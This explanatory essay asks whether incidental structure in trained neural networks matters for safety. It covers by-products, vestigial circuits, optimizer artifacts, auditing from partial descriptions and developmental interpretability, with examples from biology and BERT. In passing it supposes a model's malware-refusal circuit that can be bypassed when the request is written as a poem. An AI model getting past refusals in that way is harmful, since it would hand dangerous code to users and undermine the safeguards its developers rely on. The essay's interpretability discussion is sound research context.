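# Whether incidental internal structure in AI systems matters for safety if it still drives behavior

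## What incidental structure is and how training leaves it in a network

Incidental structure in a neural network is any pattern in its weights or activity that exists for some reason other than improving the network's performance in training. The pattern may be a circuit (a group of parts that carry out one step of a computation), a direction in the network's activity that represents a concept, or a regular way of weighting some words of a text over others. Safety researchers look for patterns of these kinds and use them to infer what a system represents, what it aims at and how it will act. Some of the patterns they find made the network better at its task, while others are by-products, leftovers from early training, accidents of the random starting point or artifacts of the training algorithm. Researchers disagree about whether a pattern's origin matters for safety once the pattern affects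 what the system does.

### What gradient descent selects

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up signals from the layer before and passes on a result. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each neuron affects the next, and a large language model has billions of them. They start at random values set by a number called the random seed, which also sets the order of the training examples. If two training runs differ only in their seed, any differences between the resulting networks are due to chance.

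Training also needs a score. The loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For a language model that mostly means how badly it predicted the next token, a word or piece of a word. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one small step for every weight *w*:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss *L* with respect to that weight, or how fast the loss would rise if the weight rose slightly. The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Reinforcement learning aims to increase a reward rather than reduce a loss, but the weights still move in small steps in whichever direction improves the score.

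The circuits in a trained network form over many thousands of training steps, without anyone designing them. Training selected a structure if the structure arose or stayed because it lowered the loss or raised the reward. All other structure is incidental. Selection theorems, which are results about what any sufficiently good performer must contain, are meant to identify selected structure. The way to tell the two kinds apart is to remove the benefit, train again, and see whether the structure still appears.

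The update rule has no step that removes useless structure. If a small change to a weight would not affect the loss, the gradient for that weight is zero and the update leaves it unchanged, whether or not it is part of anything useful. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Even with weight decay, a useless pattern can survive if it shares its weights with a useful one.

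### By-products and exaptation

Biologists had a version of this argument decades earlier. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) criticized their colleagues for assuming that each trait of an organism exists because natural selection favored it. Their example was the spandrels of St. Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the round arches that support the central dome. These spaces are a by-product of resting a dome on arches, but mosaicists filled each one with an evangelist and a river so aptly that a visitor might think the spaces were built to hold the mosaics.

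A by-product in this sense can still be useful. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a modeling study of human ancestry, reports that in its model large brains evolved as a by-product of selection on ovarian follicles but were still beneficial on balance for early humans.

Three years after the spandrels paper, *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) introduced the term for features that now help an organism but that selection did not build for their current role. The term covers by-products that never had a role before and features that selection built for another job, such as feathers, which may have served for insulation before flight. One of the paper's examples comes from Darwin. The unfused joints in a young mammal's skull help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles have the same joints and only need to get out of an egg, which suggests that the joints did not evolve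 to help with birth.

Darwin is using the counterfactual test there too, with birds and reptiles as the case where the benefit is missing. Some biologists objected that a feature's history is often impossible to reconstruct. Gould and Vrba granted that history is harder to establish than present use, but held that the right evidence, such as a key fossil, could settle it. Neural network researchers can establish a feature's history more easily, because they can save copies of a network throughout training and rerun the training with one thing changed.

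### Four sources, with a network for each

The closest thing to a spandrel in a language model concerns planning. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes text position by position, and what it computes at one position is available at later ones. Researchers have found that a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity) can partly predict tokens beyond the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations. Under "pre-caching", training pushes the model to compute features that are useful only later. Under "breadcrumbs", the model computes the features it needs for the next token, and these happen to help later too.

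In ordinary training, errors at later positions send gradients back to the computations at earlier ones, and only those gradients can reward a model for preparing for later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without them, a method they call myopic training, and compared the results with normally trained models. In one version of an artificial task designed to reward preparation, the answer always depended on a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. The normal model reached a loss of 0.0074, while the myopic model's loss was 1.26, no better than always outputting zero. On ordinary text, the gap was small for models the size of GPT-2, so most of the forward-looking information in them was a by-product. The gap was no longer negligible in a model of 2.8 billion parameters.

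Strictly, the features in the small models are selected structure because they help predict the next token, and only their value for later tokens is incidental. The result also doesn't carry over from one scale or task to another. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's early computation reveals about its later output. For text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens, while for path-finding problems it stayed high much further ahead. This measurement shows how far ahead the information reaches but, unlike myopic training, can't distinguish preparation for later tokens from breadcrumbs.

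Vestigial circuits are mechanisms that were useful early in a training run and remain after they are no longer needed. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the researcher Naomi Saphra compared such leftovers to the human tailbone. She pointed out that language models early in training behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and show richer linguistic patterns only later. A likely example of a vestigial circuit is the early shortcut that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) inferred in networks that classify strings of brackets, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* The shortcut had no detectable effect on familiar inputs. A vestigial circuit was selected structure while it was useful, but it counts as incidental in the finished network because no present benefit explains why it is there.

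Chance can also determine which features a neuron responds to. Interpretability researchers often find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. The usual explanation is that the data contain more features than the network has neurons, so some features have to share. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that sharing also arises when the network has more than enough neurons. At the start of training, each feature is by chance slightly better matched to one neuron than to the rest, and training strengthens that match. If two features start out best matched to the same neuron, they may both end up there.

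With *n* features and *m* neurons, any two features share a favorite neuron with probability 1/*m*, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2*m* such pairs on average. For 256 features and 256 neurons that is about 128 pairs, and with 4,096 neurons it is still about eight. In the simplest model, roughly half of these collisions last, namely those in which one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down, so the two remain distinguishable. But that model presents features one at a time. Features that often occur together would interfere with each other, so they should share neurons by accident less often. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the mechanism is established in stylized settings and has turned up in trained models too, but that finding a mixed neuron is not enough to tell whether crowding or luck produced it.

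The remaining source is training itself, through the architecture's constraints and the optimizer's quirks. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (de Jong, Meigel and Rulands, 2025) uses methods from the physics of materials to study how weights organize themselves. It scores each neuron's connectivity by multiplying the neuron's share of the weight coming into its layer by its share of the weight going out. The theory, which makes no use of what the data are about, starts from small random weights and predicts that an even spread of connectivity is unstable. A neuron that begins slightly better connected gains at the expense of its neighbors, and well-connected neurons in successive layers link up into a channel running from input to output.

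Channels appeared in small networks trained on four unrelated datasets, which included handwritten digits, wine quality and house prices. The part of each network under study had ten layers of about ten neurons. Channels failed to form when the starting weights were widely spread, and some of those networks were still accurate, so channels aren't necessary for good performance. But they were also missing from networks that had trained badly. de Jong and colleagues conclude that the channels are "not necessarily involved in the function" of the network and may still help or constrain its learning. The claim that channels are independent of the data is about where they come from and leaves open whether they do anything.

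Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, leaves a cleaner artifact. It rescales each weight's step according to that weight's own recent gradients, so the coordinates in which the weights are stored affect training, unlike in plain gradient descent. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. In theory, no position in the list should be special, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's function unchanged. Yet in a model with 200 million parameters, they found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions in a typical layer.

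Elhage and colleagues then applied the rotation. The test loss stayed near 3.02, changing by less than it varies between random seeds. Models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the shared list. After ruling out the normalization step and rounding error, Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that the Adam optimizer was the cause. Training a small transformer with plain gradient descent instead removes the effect, so Adam is almost certainly the cause in models of that size.

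### Why it arose, why it persists, what it does now

Whether a structure is an artifact and whether it does anything are separate questions, but people often assume that an artifact does nothing, or that a structure that does something can't be an artifact. Why a structure arose is a question about the network's training history. Why it persists depends on what would happen to the loss, or to the weights under weight decay, if it started to fade. Finding out what it does now requires causal tests on the finished network, such as ablation, which means disabling a part and watching the outputs.

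Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are incidental. These are extreme values at a few tokens, often the same tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning (attention sinks). Some researchers consider the extreme values a side effect of the architecture, since engineers can shrink them with little loss of performance. Others consider them functional, citing among other things a proof that attention sinks are necessary for a certain class of computations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the side-effect view by building a model with a separate channel that should have made the extreme values unnecessary in the representation it decodes from, but they still appeared. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found support for both views. They traced the joint appearance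 of massive activations and attention sinks to where the standard design places its normalization step, and changing that separated the two. But they also found that massive activations work as built-in constants that the rest of the model relies on.

How a structure originated also doesn't always determine whether it persists. *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers with a built-in bias toward certain positions, which helped a circuit for looking up information to form. When training left the bias free, the models came to depend on it and collapsed once the experimenters switched it off. When they faded it out gradually during training, the models ended up with a circuit that worked without it, but abrupt removal failed. The experimenters added the bias on purpose, so it isn't itself incidental structure,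 but models that started with the same bias differed in whether they still needed it after training.

For safety, the natural way to sort incidental structure is by its present effect on outputs. Some of it affects outputs on inputs like those in training, as the breadcrumbs in small language models do. Some affects outputs only on other inputs, as the bracket shortcut seems to. Some affects no outputs at all, such as the alignment of extreme values with particular coordinates. The evidence for that last example is unusually strong because the algebra of rotation holds for every possible input. Ablation tests seldom provide such strong evidence, because if disabling a part changes nothing on familiar inputs, the part may be idle or may matter only on inputs nobody has tried.

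The dispute over safety concerns incidental structure that affects outputs, whether on familiar inputs or only on new ones. One side holds that the origin of such structure is irrelevant, because the resulting behavior is equally safe or dangerous however the structure arose. The other side holds that structure training never favored behaves unpredictably on new inputs and misleads the people who inspect it, so judging a system's safety requires knowing where its parts came from.

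## The case that origin makes no difference once a structure drives behavior

A trained network is a file of weights and the code that runs them. A copy of the network run on another computer will answer as the original does, even though that computer never trained anything. This fact is the basis for the view that a structure's origin doesn't matter once the structure affects behavior. Supporters can add that training also puts pressure on accidental structure, and that a part's purpose is separate from its effects.

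### The complete network fixes the output

Let *S* be the complete network, *x* an input, *y* the output, and *H* the training history, which includes the random seed, the data and every step of gradient descent. Then

P(*y* | *x*, *S*, *H*) = P(*y* | *x*, *S*)

The probability of an output *y* given the input, the network *S* and the network's history *H* equals the probability given only the input and the network. They are equal because running a network takes only the input and the network, and the history influenced the output only by setting the weights. In statistical terms, *S* screens off *H* from *y*, meaning that learning *H* doesn't improve the prediction for anyone who knows *S*.

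Chatbots often give different answers to the same question because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the network computes. The equation still holds if the random draw is added to it, so that the output depends on *x*, *S* and the draw. The draw happens when the network runs and doesn't depend on how training went.

Suppose training rewarded a network for refusing to write malware, and a refusal circuit formed as a result. By an extremely unlikely coincidence, a random number generator produced the same weights for a second network. Selection shaped the circuit only in the first network, but both networks refuse the same requests, and the same tricks get past both. Ablating the same part of each network also has the same effect, since the remaining weights are identical. If the harm a system does depends only on its outputs and its circumstances,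 the two networks are equally dangerous in the same circumstances.

*S* has to include everything that affects the output, such as the architecture, the hardware's numerical precision and any memory the system keeps between conversations. Predicting the effect of further training requires more information. The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, so two networks with equal weights but different averages would have different weights after the next training step. Once *S* includes those averages, the rest of the history again adds nothing to the prediction.

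History can still help to predict which inputs a network will get. If the input isn't fixed in advance, the probability of an output is a sum over possible inputs:

P(*y* | *S*, *H*) = Σₓ P(*y* | *x*, *S*) · P(*x* | *S*, *H*)

*H* remains in the last factor. If a bank trained a network, the network will probably get many questions about loans. But that reflects who the bank's customers are, and the network's response to any given question is the same whoever trained it.

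### Training acts on whatever affects familiar outputs

The screening-off equation would hold even for a network full of harmful accidental structures. The retention argument gives a reason to expect fewer of them, at least among structures that affect the outputs on training inputs. Gradient descent acts on those structures whatever their origin, so any that remain have survived selection during training.

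Training minimizes the average loss over *N* examples:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *t*ᵢ)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's output on example *i*, *t*ᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the error. Suppose a structure adds an amount *c*(*x*) to the output at some adjustable strength *α*, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *α* · *c*(*x*), where *g* is what the rest of the network produces. The slope of the loss with respect to that strength is

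∂*L*/∂*α* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ · *c*(*x*ᵢ)

where ℓ′ᵢ is how fast the loss on example *i* rises as the output rises. If the structure adds nothing on any training input, every term is zero and the gradient leaves it alone. If it does add something, its effects enter the sum. Training strengthens it when those effects lower the loss on average, and weakens it when they raise the loss.

Suppose a network is trained on four examples and the loss is half the squared error. The structure adds *α* to the output on two of them. Without it, the network's answer would be 1 too low on one of these and right on the other. The errors are therefore *α* − 1 and *α*, and the slope of the average loss with respect to *α* is (2*α* − 1)/4. If the random seed starts the structure at full strength, *α* = 1, the slope is positive and training weakens it. If the structure starts at zero, the slope is negative and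 training strengthens it. Both runs end at *α* = 0.5, so the data determine the final strength even though chance set the starting one. If the network is right on the other two examples, the average loss at *α* = 0.5 is 0.0625, half its value at either starting point.

A structure that arose by chance but was retained in training counts as selected in the finished network. The retention argument therefore leaves fewer structures in dispute, because much of the structure that began as an accident and now affects familiar outputs would no longer be incidental.

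Biologists have a similar argument about exaptation. In *Biofunctions* (2021), the philosopher Ruth Millikan recalls her earlier suggestion that a trait with a new role has probably been under recent selection for that role, whatever it originally evolved to do. She also accepts Peter Schwartz's correction that things other than selection can preserve a trait.

The correction also applies to networks. The gradient is an average, so a structure that helps slightly on many common inputs can survive even if it does serious damage on a few rare ones. The strength *α* also isn't a single weight, so a harmful structure, like a useless one, can survive by sharing weights with useful circuits. In reinforcement learning, two different answers may earn the same reward, so a structure can change which one the model gives without changing the score. Training may also stop before a small slope has had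 much effect. Survival is therefore evidence that no easy change would have lowered the loss by much, which is a weaker conclusion than that the structure is useful.

### What a part is for and what it will do

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins gave an account of function on which a part can have a function even if it arose by accident. To explain how an assembly line makes its product, we break the work into simpler tasks and show how they fit together. A worker's function on the line is whatever task the explanation relies on. More exactly, a part has the function of doing something, relative to an analysis of a system's capacity, if the part can do it and the analysis correctly explains the capacity partly by citing that ability.

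Cummins describes a sundial that nobody made. When an ancient building collapsed, a stone fragment fell onto a zodiac mosaic and stuck there, and the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. A visitor who says that the stone casts a shadow to show the time is right about its function, and would be wrong only to think that this is why the stone is there. Cummins also considers pigeons whose flight no longer helps them survive. Their wings would still have the function of enabling flight, because anatomists would still need the wings to explain how pigeons fly.

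Interpretability research mostly follows this pattern. Researchers pick something a model can do, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and explain it through simpler operations that particular parts of the model perform. They can do this without any record of training.

The main rival accounts define function by history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) says that an item has a "proper function", roughly, if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and it exists because they did. Hearts have the proper function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts helped spread the genes for hearts by pumping blood. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) likewise identifies a trait's proper function with the effect for which natural selection favored it. Neander argues that biology needs a notion of function that sets a standard, and that such a notion has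 to involve history.

If a thing's function comes from its history, the thing can fail to perform that function and still have it. A can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. On Cummins's definition, only something able to pump can function as a pump, so a heart that can no longer pump has lost that function. Millikan points out that this definition also gives clouds the function of making rain, although clouds have no purpose and a cloud that produces no rain isn't defective.

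The best-known test case is Swampman, which the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, reduces Davidson's body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson held that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words, because it has no past dealings with the things it seems to talk about. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, argues that because Swampman also lacks an evolutionary history, none of its organs works properly or improperly, except relative to an observer's interests.

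But Millikan accepts that Swampman would behave like Davidson. She notes that someone who examined Swampman could infer that Davidson is tall, speaks French with an accent and can be persuaded to play the piano. Examining other people would reveal much less about Davidson, although they share his evolutionary history and Swampman has no history at all. The screening-off equation applies here because Swampman's structure is a better guide to what Davidson will do than a shared history.

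Defenders of proper functions can accept that a structure's origin makes no difference to its present effects. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that proper functions help physiologists explain how bodies work even though those functions lack the relevant causal power. A heart's muscle and valves make it pump. Evolution favored ancestral hearts for pumping, which explains why the muscle exists but adds nothing to the force of the next beat.

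The two networks with identical weights show what follows for safety. Suppose their refusal circuits have the same flaw and let through any malware request written as a poem. If Millikan's account carries over to trained networks, the trained circuit is malfunctioning, because it fails at the thing training selected it to do. The circuit in the accidental twin isn't malfunctioning, because it isn't for anything. The malware is the same in both cases. (Carrying the account over takes some adjustment, since her definition depends on copying and gradient descent repeatedly alters one network.)

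We also can't always predict how a part will behave in new conditions from the function it was selected for. Millikan discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which fruit flies exposed to high temperatures over many generations develop thicker skins. These skins would also protect the flies from cold, although cold played no part in their evolution. We learn this from how the skin insulates, since a record of which flies survived the heat wouldn't be enough by itself.

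### Random interiors that do reliable work

If unselected structure were bound to be unreliable, a network made mostly of random weights should perform badly. Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas tested this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They filled the attention and feed-forward layers of two-layer transformers with random numbers and froze them. They trained only the embedding, which turns each token and its position into a list of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the final list into a prediction.

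There were four main tasks. In modular addition, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the lookup task, it reads up to 30 pairs of markers and values, is then given one of the markers again, and must produce the matching value. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and determining whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts. Width is the length of the list of numbers at each position. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

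| Task | Random interior, width 1,024 | Fully trained transformer, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 | Random interior, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Lookup | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 53.0% | 26.6% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 87.3% |

The frozen interior had about 25 million weights, which was 97.6% to 99.6% of the model, depending on the task. Zhong and Andreas attribute the fully trained transformer's lower score on parentheses to poor training settings, so it isn't evidence that random interiors are better. The parentheses task is the least demanding of the four. A simplified transformer whose attention just adds up the earlier tokens scored 97% on it, but only 18% on lookup and 26% on ten-digit addition.

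The random interiors work because a wide random network already computes many functions, and training can find inputs for which one of them solves the task. In the modular addition models, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42% in fully trained models. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%. So the useful computation occupied a small part of activation space but was spread across many neurons. The models also developed attention patterns seen in fully trained ones. In the lookup task, each value attended to its own marker, and the final marker then attended to the matching value.

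These models still needed a trained input layer to steer activity to where the random weights happened to do something useful. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on new modular addition problems fell to 0.4%, no better than guessing. The experiment shows that accidental parts can be reliable components once training has settled how the network uses them, but it gives no reason to expect them to be useful on their own.

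The random interiors also had limits. A small model with a random interior memorized 4.5% of about 262,000 arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one memorized 80.5%. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best random-interior model had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training, and wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense. Random interiors also became much worse at imitating other small transformers as the width of those transformers grew from 12 to 32, which suggests that random interiors can handle only computations that need few dimensions.

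Later work has narrowed which parts can stay random. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) reports that models can solve lookup tasks about as well as standard transformers when the weights that decide where to attend are random and frozen. But they fail if the attention pattern is random and fixed, and so can't respond to the input. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a frozen, random six-layer interior never beat chance on one task in 50,000 training steps. It learned something on copying and addition, but did worse than frozen layers from Google's pretrained Gemma model. That comparison used only two random seeds.

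*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that some computations need no training. With the right prompt, certain transformers with entirely random weights can reproduce a standard statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known examples, giving the closest ones the most weight. The prompt serves the same role as the trained embeddings in Zhong and Andreas's work.

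Weights can also be programmed. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), language models built transformers whose weights didn't depend on the task data. On algorithmic tasks, 76 of 78 runs reached 100% accuracy on hidden test examples. These weights weren't accidental, since the programs that produced them were meant to work, but they are further evidence that parts can produce reliable behavior without being shaped by gradient descent.

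### Complete knowledge and familiar inputs

The screening-off equation has the complete network, *S*, on both sides. A company that holds the weights has *S* in the sense that it can run the network on any input it chooses. But it can't test every input, and nobody can work out from billions of weights how the network will respond to the rest. An auditor therefore works with a partial description of *S*, and the equation doesn't rule out that the network's history adds information to that description.

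The retention argument applies only to inputs like those in training, because its sum runs over only the training examples. A structure can contribute nothing on all of those examples and a great deal on some new input, and no gradient will have acted on that effect. The bracket shortcut from the previous section seems to be an example. The random-interior models were also tested only on inputs like those in training. Their test problems were new, but they came from the same source as the training problems, with numbers of the same length and strings within the same limit.

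Cummins's account also needs a specified range of inputs. Millikan gives the example of a washing machine, whose circuit diagram describes what it does on a level floor, at about 110 volts, with ordinarily dirty clothes inside. Nothing in the machine itself marks those limits, so whoever analyzes it has to set them. Likewise, an analysis of a neural network circuit on ordinary text describes the circuit's function on ordinary text, and researchers need experiments to find out whether that description still predicts the network's behavior on other inputs.

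## The case that origin still carries information

An auditor predicts how a network will behave on untested inputs from a partial description of it, made up of test scores, ablation results and labels for some of its features. People who think a structure's origin matters base their argument on what that description leaves out.

### Auditing from a partial description

Let *D* be the auditor's description. Many different networks fit it, so a forecast has to average over them:

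P(*y* | *x*, *D*, *H*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *S*) · P(*S* | *D*, *H*)

The sum runs over every complete network *S* that fits *D*. The first factor doesn't depend on the history *H*, because once *S* is known, *H* adds no information about *y*. The second factor, the probability that the auditor is looking at *S*, does depend on *H*. So in general P(*y* | *x*, *D*, *H*) differs from P(*y* | *x*, *D*). The history helps only if the networks that fit *D* respond differently to *x* and the training records make some of them more likely than others.

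Here is an example with invented numbers. A component makes a model refuse requests for malware, and it passes every test the auditor has run. It may apply the intended rule, in which case it will work on a new kind of request with probability 0.9. Or it may be a by-product that tracks the wording of the training requests, in which case the probability is 0.5. If the auditor gives the two explanations even odds, the forecast is

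0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Now the auditor gets the training records. Suppose they contain a pattern that is four times likelier if the component applies the intended rule. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, the intended rule now has a probability of 0.8, and the forecast rises:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

Equally strong records favoring the by-product explanation would lower the forecast to 0.58. Someone with full knowledge of the network would already know which explanation was true, so they would learn nothing from the records.

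More testing can also replace the records. Each success on a new kind of request multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, if the trials are independent. Two successes would raise the forecast to about 0.81 and three to about 0.84. The records are therefore most useful when the auditor can't produce realistic new inputs. The factor of four is hard to estimate in practice, because researchers would need many components whose origin they already knew and would have to compare the records each kind leaves.

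In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested whether knowing a network's history improves predictions already based on a good description of its current state. They trained small networks on a series of tasks, then forecast how quickly each would learn a new one. One forecasting model used 748 measurements of the current network. Adding a summary of the network's history made the forecasts 21.4% worse, but the uncertainty was very large because the test set included only six training histories. A simpler summary made almost no difference.

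Hofmann and Mäder also tried to forecast the final error of 1,560 training runs on mathematical functions. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a forecast based on the run's history was 30.3% more accurate than using the current error as the forecast, and 13.1% more accurate than a model fitted to the latest measurements. After 48 passes, it was no longer more accurate than using the current error. They proposed, after seeing the results, that history helps only until the current state becomes informative about what is being predicted. Neither experiment measured how well history predicts outputs on unfamiliar inputs, which is what a safety auditor wants to predict, but the same logic suggests that history becomes less useful as the auditor's description of the system improves.

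Accuracy alone can miss some effects of a network's training history. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, yet they disagreed on about 3% of predictions and represented the images differently. In a longer run of five pairs, the internal difference remained after 50,000 further updates. An auditor could, however, have found the disagreements by running both networks.

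### What weight decay removes

A structure that is silent on every training input escapes the retention argument, and only weight decay steadily shrinks it. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay built in, changes each weight as follows:

*w* ← (1 − *ηλ*) · *w* − *η* · *u*

Here *u* is Adam's rescaled average of recent gradients, and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. Developers of large language models typically set *λ* to 0.1 (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025, *Straight to Zero*). If a weight's gradient is always zero, *u* is zero too, and the fraction of the weight left after *t* steps is (1 − *ηλ*)ᵗ.

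With a learning rate of 0.0001, the decay is 0.00001 per step. After 100,000 steps, about 37% of the weight remains (0.99999^100,000). Shrinking it to 1% would take about 460,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. If the rate falls linearly to zero, as Bergsma and colleagues recommend, about 61% of the weight remains after the same 100,000 steps.

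A structure's effect can fade faster than its weights. An effect that depends on the product of two such weights falls to about 14% at the constant rate. The calculation also assumes that no useful circuit shares the weights. If one does, training may preserve them, or it may rewrite them for the useful circuit and destroy the silent structure as a side effect. In all of these cases, the structure's effect on unfamiliar inputs has no influence on whether it survives.

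Training records can expose some of these structures. If a circuit was active on ordinary inputs early in training and later became inactive, a copy of the network saved during the active period can be used to observe that activity. The records are no better than the auditor's tests at finding a structure that was inactive from the start.

### How a leftover can look essential

Naomi Saphra, who compared leftover structures to the human tailbone in The Gradient, argues more broadly for studying training. Researchers often find a pattern in a finished network that fits its behavior and conclude that the network relies on it. She calls looking only at the finished network "interpretability creationism" and proposes repeating the analysis on copies saved during training.

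She gives an example from her own work. She and her coauthors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the models formed clusters, which handled new inputs differently. They suspected that training runs became trapped in one cluster or another, but the runs in the worse cluster might just have been slower, and they couldn't tell which from the finished networks. In copies saved during training, models near the center of either cluster became more strongly tied to it as training continued, though some other models moved to the better cluster.

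Saphra accepts that researchers can establish some claims from the finished network alone, such as that a neuron responds to some property, and she agrees that causal claims need interventions. But she argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that interventions on a finished network can also mislead. For example, an attention head, one of the parts of a transformer that determine which other words it draws on, may specialize early in training. The model then develops a richer method that doesn't need the head, but by then other parts have adjusted to cancel the head's output.

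Suppose an old attention head adds 3 to an internal quantity and a later part of the model has learned to subtract 3, so the two cancel out. If a researcher disables only the head, the later part still subtracts 3, and the model's answers get worse. This looks like evidence that the model uses the head, although removing both parts would have changed nothing.

Better ablation methods can catch some of these cases. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the harm from deleting information that a component carries from the harm of inserting a misleading value in its place. To reduce the second kind of harm, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences where it had to supply the right name. For the median component, this method did 11.1%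 as much damage as setting the output to zero.

In the example above, their method would replace the head's output with a constant 3 and correctly find no damage. It would fail if the head's output varied with the input and the later part tracked it, because no constant would keep the two in balance. So an auditor can avoid some false evidence of use without training records, but entangled leftovers can still produce such evidence.

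Studying training is another way to check whether a structure is responsible for an ability. If it is, Saphra says in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the two should arise together. Several research programs now take a similar approach. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "developmental interpretability", which starts from the idea that how a model's properties developed may explain what is hard to analyze in one saved copy. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms networks learn and have done less to explain why they form.

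### Grammar and attention in BERT

The best-known experiment of this kind used BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In the sentence "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly", while another links it to "builds". Earlier researchers had observed these heads and shown that removing them hurt the model more than removing others, which seemed good evidence that BERT used them for grammar.

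In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues measured how accurately attention heads picked out each word's grammatical partner in 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. If this structure mattered, models with more of it might be expected to do better. But the heads' accuracy did not correlate significantly with either the loss or scores on a grammar test, in which a model has to prefer "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself". This gave the researchers reason to doubt the structure's importance, though Saphra has since cautioned that differences between seeds may be too small to reveal an effect.

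The researchers then trained new models and tracked them from the start of training. In all three runs, grammatical attention rose abruptly near step 20,000 as the loss fell steeply. Scores on the grammar test jumped soon afterward. This order fits the idea that the structure made the ability possible, but some third change could have caused both.

To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective:

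*L* = *L*₀ + *λ* · *G*

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss, *G* measures the attention between grammatically linked words, and *λ* here is the strength of the added term. The term penalizes this structure when *λ* is positive and rewards it when *λ* is negative. The table gives averages over three seeds. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
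|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, neither jump appeared and the models stayed worse at grammar. Promoting it made both jumps happen earlier but left the models with a much higher loss. So more grammatical attention isn't always better, even though models with very little of it do badly.

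Brief suppression gave a small advantage at 100,000 steps, which had disappeared by 300,000. Chen and colleagues think brief suppression gave the models time to learn a competing strategy that relies more on distant words. That strategy emerged at around step 6,000 in the suppressed models. If suppression continued well past that step, the later spike in grammatical attention did not occur. The worst time to end suppression was during the transition.

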